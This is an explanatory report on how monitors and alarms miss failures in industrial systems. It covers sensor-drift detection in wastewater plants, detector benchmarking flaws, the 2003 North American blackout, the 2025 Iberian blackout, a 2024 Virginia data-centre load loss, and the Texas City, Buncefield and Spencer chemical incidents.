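Recalibration occasionally checks a sensor against an outside reference. *A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* notes that a recalibrated sensor in a wastewater plant often shows a sudden jump although the water hasn't changed. The size of the jump shows how far off the sensor had been. A monitor that has only the sensor's recent history may well miss the drift and then flag the recalibration as a fault.

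Monitors can also use other measurements in the plant as a reference. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* simulated drift, a frozen value and three other faults in a sensor that was part of a control loop. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which learns from normal data how the measurements usually vary together. PCA detected the faults with 98.2% accuracy, typically in less than 3.75 hours. So a monitor that also uses measurements from the rest of the plant can detect some sensor faults inside a feedback loop.

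PCA doesn't always do so well. *Label-free anomaly detection in wastewater treatment plants via enhanced independent component analysis* tests an ammonia sensor with a constant offset equal to 15% of the signal's total variation. The PCA residual index missed the fault entirely, and two other PCA indices caught only parts of it. The paper's own method, which separates the signals differently, did better, so the data contained information about the fault that the PCA residual index did not use. By contrast, switching methods would not have helped detect the joint error in the three-node grid.

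### What learned detectors add

Many recent detectors learn normal behaviour from data instead of using equations. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on fault-free runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant from the previous section. The network reconstructs the latest sensor values from recent history and the other sensors, and its reconstruction error replaces the residual.

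Ammar Khodja and colleagues describe a weakness of many methods that detect faults by learning a plant's normal behaviour. One model has to cover every operating condition the plant has seen, so it is broad enough to include moderate faults. The methods then detect sensor drift only when it has grown well past the point where early action was possible. The researchers propose a separate model for each operating condition but haven't tested this yet. They used 22 known pairs of connected sensors to test whether the links their network learned match the plant's real connections. In several configurations the network failed to recover all the pairs it needed, so engineers can't rely on those links to find the cause of an alarm.

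*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) notes that the literature regards Faults 3 and 9 of the Tennessee Eastman process, both changes in the temperature of a feed stream, as "undetectable". *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) claims better detection of several hard faults, including Fault 9. Both can be right, because "undetectable" here means that the usual methods failed, not that anyone has proved a healthy plant could produce the same data. Such a proof is possible for a critical measurement.

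Such claims are hard to judge because researchers have often used poor methods to score detectors. Under a widely used rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading during a fault is scored as if it had flagged them all. Suppose a fault lasts 100 readings and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. It has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one reading during the fault, and the rule then counts all 100 as detected. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites an earlier finding that random scores beat every leading model under this rule on two benchmarks from water systems. The rule is especially unsuitable for slow drift, because an alarm in the last hour counts as much as one in the first.

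Newer scoring rules are better but can still be misused. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random scores, mainly on 250 data series. In a single run, random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's result on at most 11% of the series under any of the new rules. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, that share rose to 98% for one popular rule but stayed at 8% for rules based on precision and recall, which penalise false alarms more heavily when faults are rare. A published score therefore means little unless the researchers say how many runs they tried.

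The test data also have problems. *PaAno* (2026) points out that some readings labelled as anomalies look exactly like normal ones, and *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that simple methods tend to beat elaborate ones once researchers correct for flawed benchmarks and scoring. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* cites an analysis that may help explain why simple methods do well. It found that in the two water benchmarks, single sensors deviate from their own normal behaviour during almost all of the anomalies. These benchmarks contain no long stretches in which every sensor looks normal and only the relation between sensors is wrong, so a high score on them shows little about how well a method detects the faults that are hardest to see.

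## How have electricity grids deteriorated while control rooms saw nothing wrong?

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the program that raised alarms in an Ohio control room stopped working while the grid was failing. The control room's computers were still collecting correct measurements, but the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. They realized otherwise only about twenty minutes before a blackout that affected some 50 million people.

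Two later events show other ways that control rooms can miss problems. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, operators could see the voltage, but the collapse took less than 90 seconds and their screens did not show some of its causes. In Virginia in 2024, data centres disconnected themselves from the grid in a way that grid operators had not anticipated. All three cases involved conventional automation, and none of the investigators attributes the events to AI.

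### The alarm program stalls

FirstEnergy, an electricity company, ran the high-voltage grid around Cleveland and Akron. On the day of the 2003 blackout, its control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program probably got stuck on a single event and kept running while new data piled up and overflowed its input buffers. Engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

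The rest of the energy management system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring control centres, which therefore had accurate information about FirstEnergy's grid. FirstEnergy's own operators could have found the same information by checking their displays one at a time, but they had no reason to do so.

Between 14:20 and 14:25, some remote terminals in substations stopped working. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup server. Such a transfer protects against hardware failure, but the fault was in the software, so the alarm program was still stalled on the backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

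With both servers down, screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid values, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who began working on the problem without telling the operators. They finished restarting the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff didn't check with the control room, and the operators didn't know they had lost their alarms.

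The IT staff learned of the alarm failure at 15:42, when an operator told them that nothing seemed to be updating. They discussed a cold reboot of the whole system with the control room. The operators decided against it because they considered the grid precarious by then, and the reboot would have left them with even fewer functions for an unknown time. Late that night, FirstEnergy and the software's supplier concluded that only a cold reboot could have restored the alarms.

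### Three trees and a series of phone calls

Meanwhile, the grid was losing its main lines into Cleveland.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit, shuts down | Operators ask other plants for voltage support |
| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | Last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
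| 14:41–14:54 | | Both servers fail |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | IT staff restart the server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are failing | An operator reports the computer trouble to IT |
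| 15:45 | | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the wider cascade begins | |

The three lines that hit trees were all carrying less than their emergency ratings when they failed: Harding–Chamberlin was at 44%, Hanna–Juniper at 88% and Star–South Canton at 93%. Power lines sag as they heat up, but the investigators blame the trees, which had grown into space that the company should have kept clear. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which then heated and sagged further.

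People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed the trouble and called. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, asked about the first disconnection of the Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. They discussed the call at 14:51 and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke".

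From 15:35 the calls became more frequent. A power plant reported voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened near the Perry nuclear plant. Perry's operator called three times, warning on the third call that the unit was close to shutting down. FirstEnergy's operators now suspected a fault, but one of them thought it must be "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew then reported seeing a tree touch a line but named the wrong one, and the operator could see power flowing on the line they named. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff thought that AEP must have lost something major.

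The operators had some reason to discount the calls. Suppose they expected an alarm for 99 out of every 100 line losses. The absence of an alarm would then divide the odds of a loss by about 100, and a caller would need very strong evidence to overcome that. Once the alarm program had stopped, the absence of alarms carried no information, and the callers were the best source the operators had. But the operators believed the alarm system was working, so they still weighed the calls against it.

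The control room's organisation made the clues harder to combine. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the one responsible for transmission, each kept their own handwritten log, and no wall map showed which lines were in service. The Task Force names the operators' failure to share information as the most critical reason for the delay.

### The regional coordinator's missing estimate

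The control centre at MISO, the region's reliability coordinator, should have caught what FirstEnergy missed. MISO ran a state estimator of the kind described earlier and fed the result into a contingency analysis program, which simulated the loss of each important line or generator in turn to check whether the grid could survive it.

At about 12:15 the estimator's result differed greatly from the measurements, because the software still treated a disconnected line in Indiana as in service. An analyst corrected this and obtained a good solution at 13:00. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch, thinking the system was back to normal.

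MISO discovered the mistake at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. This time it failed because the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had gone out of service after touching a tree at 14:02. The line belonged to another coordinator's area, and its status was not automatically sent to MISO's software. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, so the engineer spent about twenty minutes trying to solve a model that wrongly included it. The software produced a good solution at 15:41 and was running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. Losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it disabled the estimator.

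MISO received data about Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05. Its screens showed that some circuit breakers had changed status, but an operator had to look up which line they belonged to. Nobody connected them to Harding–Chamberlin until that evening, after the blackout. Another MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, still treated Harding–Chamberlin as in service. When MISO called FirstEnergy at 15:36 to warn of an overload if Hanna–Juniper failed, Hanna–Juniper had already been out of service for four minutes.

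AEP and its own coordinator, PJM, had better information but chose the wrong remedy. At 15:35 they began arranging to cut scheduled power transfers by 350 MW to relieve the Star–South Canton line, not knowing that Hanna–Juniper was out of service. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so they paused to confirm why this one was so large. Star–South Canton failed within minutes. The investigators later calculated that the cut would have done little anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only disconnecting many customers around Cleveland would have helped.

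### Would working alarms have prevented the blackout?

The blackout had causes besides the alarm failure, including overgrown trees and a grid that was already in a weak position. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force groups the causes into poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from the coordinators. FirstEnergy trimmed trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry, and the reliability organisation NERC had no standard for clearing vegetation at the time.

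FirstEnergy also knew too little about the state of its grid, even when its computers worked. It ran no contingency analysis after losing Eastlake 5 and did not routinely run such studies. In the investigators' simulations, the grid could not safely survive some further losses once the Harding–Chamberlin line was lost. The same simulations with Eastlake 5 running showed no overload above emergency limits.

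After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, the rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive any single loss. The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree 26 minutes after that failure. Even with a working alarm, an operator who acted within the permitted time could still have lost the second line.

But an alarm at 15:05 would have given operators an hour before the Sammis–Star line failed, which the investigators regard as the turning point. By the time it failed, the loss of larger lines had overloaded the lower-voltage lines, which were sagging and disconnecting one after another. Sammis–Star's protective relay divides the measured voltage by the current, and a low result normally means a short circuit. That afternoon the voltage was so low and the current so high that the relay disconnected the line, although it had not touched a tree and had no short circuit.

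According to the investigators' model, disconnecting 1,500 MW of customer load around Cleveland and Akron, about 12% of FirstEnergy's total load that afternoon, would have prevented the blackout if done before 16:05:57. Before the Star–South Canton line's final failure at 15:41, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW would probably have been enough to keep the Sammis–Star line in service.

It's less clear that FirstEnergy would have disconnected customers even if its alarms had worked. Its written procedures for overloads included this step, but it followed none of them that day, largely because its operators did not know for most of the afternoon that the grid might need it. Working alarms would have given the operators time and a much better chance to respond, but they had no simulator training for emergencies, and the company had few circuit breakers that could disconnect customers remotely. Even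 after the operators recognised the trouble, they neither declared an emergency nor disconnected customers. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of load across eight US states and Ontario, and some areas waited four days for power.

### A rule for alarms that stop

NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, now requires transmission operators and balancing authorities (which match generation to demand) to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. The requirement is in *TOP-010-1*, and a parallel standard extends it to regional coordinators such as MISO.

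NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples of monitors for alarm processors. In the usual design, the alarm processor sends a short signal at regular intervals, and a separate timer raises a warning if the signal stops. Silence then indicates a fault instead of normal operation, because a stalled processor can't send the signal. NERC removed the word "independent" from a draft of the rule, so the monitor may be part of the same system, but it must keep working when the alarm processor stalls.

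How well a heartbeat works depends on which part of the program sends it. Diagnostics at 15:08 showed all of FirstEnergy's processes running while the alarms were frozen, so a heartbeat that proves only that a process is running would also have missed the failure. A stronger test would feed an artificial event into the measurements every few minutes and check that an alarm reaches the operators' screens. The rule leaves the choice of test to the companies.

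The same standard requires companies to have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data. NERC's examples include flagging a value whose time stamp shows that it has not been updated within a set period. Such a flag could have exposed the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout was the most severe on the European system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. It was also Europe's first blackout caused by a cascade of excessive voltage.

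Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, so voltage tends to rise on sunny days, when rooftop panels supply local demand and long lines carry less power.

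ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how several sources of voltage control were weak at once. Spain's wind and solar plants mostly ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell in proportion to the useful power they generated. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 units after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. When many plants cut their output quickly, the voltage jumps.

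Some conventional power stations did not adjust their reactive power closely enough to the required values. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and they faced no financial penalty for missing those values. Cambridge's energy policy research group counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south (EPRG, 2026).

Spain also used shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Earlier that day, voltage and power on the grid had been oscillating, and low voltage during the swings had forced operators to disconnect some reactors. Operators damped the oscillations with a procedure agreed between France and Spain, but this also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and the grid collapsed too quickly for staff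 to switch in the rest.

A wind and solar site in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, removing 355 MW of generation. The site had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage up. The higher voltage triggered protective devices elsewhere, which disconnected more generators and raised the voltage further. Spain lost 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and another 928 MW across several provinces a second later. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid fell out of sync with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco disconnected.

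Automatic defences disconnected customers, the standard remedy when a grid has too little generation, but ENTSO-E writes that these defences could not stop a blackout driven by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

### What the operators could and could not see

The high voltage was already known. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, notes that Spain had persistent overvoltage before the blackout, with repeated breaches of the limits and frequent disconnections. EPRG also writes that the rise was not unexpected, and calls the response slow and inadequate. It was slow because staff switched the reactors by hand and because voltage-regulating transformers wait before acting, to avoid needless switching. Conventional plants also delivered less than the rules required, and too few plants could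 adjust the voltage dynamically, which partly explains why the response was inadequate.

Before the Iberian blackout, the displayed voltage gave little warning of how close the grid was to collapse. According to Modern Power Systems, the 400 kV network was below 420 kV at 12:32:00, with no notable oscillations. Spain's upper limit was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, which left almost no margin above Spain's limit. The blackout was complete 87 seconds after the apparently acceptable reading. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) gives 30 seconds for the cascade from the Granada loss to the complete blackout.

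Rooftop solar panels were much harder to monitor. Grid operators normally don't have measurements from each house. They see only the net load, which is what customers use minus what their panels produce. If panels disconnect, the net load rises just as if people had switched on more appliances. In the 57 seconds before the Granada loss, net load in the distribution networks rose by about 317 MW. Modern Power Systems reports that the expert panel could not determine whether small generators had disconnected, demand had risen, or both. For the operators, as in the three-node grid earlier, different physical states fitted the same readings.

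The small inverters that connect solar panels to the grid respond to the voltage at their own terminals, which can be too high while the transmission voltage is normal. Panels feeding power into a local network raise its voltage, and the transformers between the local and transmission networks adjust only after a delay. *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, World Game Workshop's account of the report, describes this sensitivity and mentions manufacturers' data showing that many inverters disconnected because of overvoltage on the day of the blackout. The amount of generation Spain lost this way is uncertain because ENTSO-E's chart of small-generator losses uses reports from a single inverter company, and its national total is an estimate.

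The weak response of some conventional plants was a different kind of hidden fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, states that its daily planning always assumed every generator met its obligations. The plan could therefore look safe even when the grid had less voltage control in reserve than planned. Many protective devices also had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid, and a wrong setting does not affect any reading until the voltage reaches it. Comparing each plant's reactive power with its target on ordinary days could have revealed the weak plants, but finding the wrong settings would have required an inspection or a test.

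Investigators also had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems. Digital Substation reports that Spain had too few precisely timed measuring instruments for investigators to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully. The operators could hardly have done so that morning if investigators could not do it in months.

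*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the European grid. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Some commentators blamed the blackout on renewable energy or low inertia. Wind and solar plants could have helped to control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The plants at fixed power factor were therefore working as specified, but the specification was wrong for a grid that depended on them so heavily. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica, which had a representative on the panel, denies any wrongdoing. The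 panel does not assign liability.

### Data centres that counted to three

Customers' equipment can also respond automatically in ways that are not modelled. On 10 July 2024, at about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV transmission line in the eastern United States. Stradford (2025), of the consultancy TRC, places the event in Virginia. The line's protection disconnected it within a fraction of a second, then tried to reconnect it because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. Three staggered attempts at each end of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds.

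The local grid lost about 1,500 MW of load at once, all of it from data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power to protect their computers and cooling, and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

Many backup systems return a site to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some of the data centres had systems that also counted disturbances. Typically, three disturbances within one minute switch the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

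When a grid suddenly loses customers, it has too much generation and lightly loaded lines, so frequency and voltage rise. Neither rise endangered the grid in this case. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107% of its nominal value, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which produce reactive power.

Operators could see the load disappear, but the interaction that caused it had been hidden. The reconnection scheme was a sensible way to restore a line, and the counter sensibly protected a data centre, but together they removed as much demand as a large city uses. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big generator, but not of this much load, and operators could not have learned how the counters were set from measurements on a normal day.

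NERC recommends that grid companies require models of how large customers respond to disturbances, study how much load a fault could remove, and account for the counters when setting reconnection schemes. In its review, NERC also mentions similar losses at cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites. It has since published a separate review of the mines (NERC, 2026).

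## How have chemical processes gone out of bounds while instruments read normal?

The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, but storage tanks and distillation towers take hours to fill, so operators have time to prevent an overflow if they know it is coming. At BP's refinery in Texas City, a crew pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without realising they were overfilling it, because the displayed level was falling.

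The explosion that followed, on 23 March 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated for two years, and its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs how far the displayed level was from the true level.

### A full tower and a falling display

The tower separated light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. It was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level transmitter covered only the range from about 4 to 9 feet above the bottom. A reading of 78% therefore meant 7.9 feet of liquid, and the transmitter could not show any level above 9 feet.

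The night crew began filling the tower at 02:15, and a high-level alarm sounded at 03:09. They kept filling until the display read 99%, which should have meant just under 9 feet, but the liquid had reached 13 feet. The written procedure called for a reading of 50%, but crews usually filled the tower well beyond that because the level tended to drop during a startup, and losing the flow from the bottom of the tower could damage a furnace.

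The day crew restarted the feed at 09:51. The board operator, who ran the unit from a central control room, kept the bottom outlet valve closed because he believed he had been told not to send that product to storage.

| Time | Displayed level | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

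The falling reading matched what the operator expected to see as a tower warmed up. He thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range.

At 12:41 the pressure rose because the liquid was squeezing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating, which had raised the pressure in earlier startups, and vented some gas. The operator also began opening the outlet valve, and by 13:02 as much liquid was leaving the tower as entering it. But the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so the contents of the tower expanded further.

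At 13:14 liquid overflowed the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the outside. The weight of the liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves, which discharged into a drum with an open stack. Flammable liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 13:20, probably when a nearby diesel truck backfired. All 15 victims were in or near temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

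### Why a submerged transmitter can read low

Many level transmitters measure a force and convert it into a level. One common design weighs a long cylinder, called a displacer, that hangs in the liquid. The liquid pushes up on the submerged part, so the cylinder seems lighter as the level rises. The transmitter assumes that the liquid has a fixed density $\rho_0$. If the true density is $\rho$ and the liquid covers a length $h$ of a cylinder of length $L$, the display shows

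$$\text{reading} = \frac{\rho}{\rho_0} \cdot \frac{h}{L}$$

Once the liquid covers the whole cylinder, $h$ equals $L$ and cannot increase. The reading is then $\rho/\rho_0$, so it depends on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. Heating makes the liquid less dense, so the reading falls. Transmitters that compare the pressure at two heights have much the same weakness when liquid covers both points.

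Suppose a submerged transmitter reads 97% in cool liquid. If heating lowers the liquid's density by a fifth, the reading drops to 78%, whether the liquid is 10 feet deep or 150. Light hydrocarbons could plausibly lose a fifth of their density when heated by more than 100°C, and the liquid returning to the Texas City tower from its furnace reached 153°C. The CSB likewise calculated how the flooded transmitter's reading depended on density, and how the feed's density depended on temperature.

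But heating raised the true level, because the same mass of liquid takes up more room when it is less dense. In the last minutes before the overflow, the liquid kept rising even though the crew was removing more than it was adding.

### The alarms that stayed silent

The tower also had a high-level switch, independent of the transmitter, that should have sounded a second alarm at 7.9 feet. The liquid passed that height during the night, but the switch did not respond, and nobody noticed the fault. The first alarm stayed on from 03:09 until the explosion, so it could not alert the day crew to anything new.

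The control room had evidence of the failed switch for almost ten hours. The switch should have sounded an alarm at a reading of about 78%, and the display stayed above that until shortly after 13:00. When the display read 97% and the alarm was silent, at least one of them had to be wrong. But to notice this, someone had to remember that the alarm should have been sounding.

Instrument technicians could have found the fault the day before, but a supervisor told them to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. Operators had already reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, and supervisors planned to repair it after the startup. The tower's sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for several years because of residue. In its preliminary findings, CSB (2005) concluded that BP should not have started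 the tower while its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were faulty.

The drum that received the overflow had its own high-level alarm, which also failed. When the pressure jumped at 13:14, the board operator noticed that this alarm had not sounded and kept treating the problem as trapped gas. Investigators later found corrosion and a hole in the alarm's float, which may explain the failure, since a float that takes in liquid stops floating. The operator had relied on the silence of a broken alarm, as the operators in Ohio had two years earlier.

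### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

The operators could have detected the overfilling without a working level instrument. At 10:10 the flow meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, because the outlet valve was closed and probably nothing was leaving. But even with the wrong figure, the balance would have exposed the fault. A barrel holds 42 gallons, and the tower held about 910 gallons per foot of height, so the level should have been rising by

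$$\frac{(20{,}000 - 4{,}100) \times 42}{24 \times 910} \approx 31 \text{ feet per hour}$$

At that rate, ten minutes of flow would fill the transmitter's entire five-foot range. Yet the display was falling.

With the outflow set to zero, the same calculation has the level rising 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 09:51, it would reach about 68 feet at 11:16, very close to the investigators' figure of 67. A complete balance would also include vapour leaving the top of the tower. In normal operation, about 40% of the feed left as light product. Even if the same share had left during the startup, and the false outflow reading had been correct, the level would still have risen by 15 feet an hour.

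The board operator knew the outlet valve was shut, so he had reason to doubt the outflow reading. But the screen he was using showed how much product was leaving the unit, but not how much liquid was entering it. To compare the two, he had to find the feed rate elsewhere and do the arithmetic himself while also running two other process units. CSB lists the poor display of this imbalance among the factors behind the overfilling.

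After 13:02 a flow balance would have shown the tower emptying, even though expansion was still pushing the liquid upwards. A running total since the morning would have been more useful, because it would have shown the tower more than three-quarters full. But running totals also add up meter errors. If the feed meter read 1% too high, the total would overstate the level by 9 feet after a day. A balance can therefore catch a closed valve within minutes, but it is poor at detecting a small leak over weeks.

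### How much did the operators' mistakes matter?

BP put more weight on the conduct of its staff. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), a trade magazine's account of the company's final investigation, BP called its personnel's failure to follow procedures one of the critical factors in the explosion. BP's interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) identified four critical factors, and the list in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) also includes trailer siting and stack design.

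The departure from procedure mattered. The procedure required operators to put the outlet valve in automatic mode with a setpoint of 50%. The controller used the same faulty transmitter, but the false reading stayed far above 50%, so the controller would have opened the valve and let liquid out. Feedback would probably have prevented this accident, whereas it caused the overdose in the chlorine example. That would have been partly luck, because the same controller would have closed the valve on a full tower if the hot liquid had brought the reading below 50%.

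But crews at Texas City had departed from procedure in most of the 19 startups of the previous five years, and the written procedure did not cover a startup that stopped overnight and resumed. The night crew's logbook entry was a single line: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." People left a morning meeting understanding that the tower would stay shut down because the storage tanks seemed full, but nobody told the crew. The one supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and BP did not replace him. BP also had not assigned a second board operator, although its staffing assessment recommended one for every startup. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

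The CSB traces these conditions to decisions higher up at BP. The company set targets for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and the refinery's central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. A low rate of personal injuries reassured managers. The rate was accurate, but it mostly reflects accidents such as slips and falls and is a poor indicator of whether a tower's alarms work.

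CSB's explanation is more useful for prevention, because replacing or retraining the board operator would have left the next crew with the same transmitter, failed switch and incomplete screen. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published by CSB in March 2025, lists 25 of the agency's 26 recommendations as successfully closed. In the remaining one, CSB asks the US workplace safety regulator to make companies review how organisational changes, including staff reductions and budget cuts, affect safety.

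### Backups that were missing at Buncefield

Less than nine months after Texas City, Tank 912 at Buncefield overflowed while its gauge was stuck and its high-level switch was disabled. Each was meant to protect against the failure of the other. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Staff knew that the gauge stuck, and one supervisor asked for another backup switch because of it, but they did not know that the existing switch might be off.

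The missing padlock mattered only because the switch's test lever had a lower position that disabled the switch. The manufacturer included that position for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. It had no use on Tank 912, and the manufacturer later added a pin to block it. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, issued by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warned other depots to lock the lever in place after each test.

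Another backup, the red emergency stop button on the gauging system's screen, was meant to close the valves on every tank, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor never tested the button. If the screen had shown no button, staff would at least have planned for an emergency without one.

People at the depot knew about some of the gaps, however. By early April 2004, they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but they kept using the tank without a working one until a replacement arrived in July. Another busy petrol tank had operated without such a switch for at least nine months.

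A flow balance would have been harder to calculate at Buncefield than at Texas City. The supervisors did not have the pipeline's flow data. They could in theory work out the flow from how fast the tank filled, but that calculation relied on the gauge and so could not check it. Tanks also sometimes supplied road tankers while filling. If the flow was about 550 cubic metres an hour, roughly 1,400 cubic metres entered Tank 912 between the gauge sticking and the overflow, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. A supervisor with access to the pipeline's meter could have noticed that it didn't match the gauge long before the tank was full.

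Supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room and sometimes set it as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. It was a good improvised check because it didn't depend on the gauge, but it worked only if someone knew the flow rate and which tank was filling. That night the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

The depot's managers had little idea how bad the problems were. Supervisors often left a stuck gauge out of the defect log if they had freed it quickly, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed. Auditors checked that safety procedures existed but not that anyone followed them. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s. Unlike the investigators at Texas City, the prosecutors did not make cost cutting a major part of their case, and the judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency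 more than cost cutting.

### An alarm in an empty water plant

In April 2007, a drinking-water plant in Massachusetts added too much sodium hydroxide, or lye, to the water overnight. Water plants add lye to make water less acidic and protect the pipes. Staff had left the treatment lines on a manual setting after routine maintenance. An alarm went off, but nobody was there to hear it, and the plant had no automatic way to notify staff elsewhere. *Descriptions of Selected Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimates that 145 people suffered chemical burns.

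MWRA (2007), a public water authority in the same state, said the incident happened in the town of Spencer. The Associated Press reported that residents began complaining of irritation and burns after early-morning showers. Officials at first described a malfunction, but CDC later attributed the incident to the manual setting. Of the 36 outbreaks linked to drinking water in 2007 and 2008, CDC lists this as the only one caused by a chemical alone, and nobody died.

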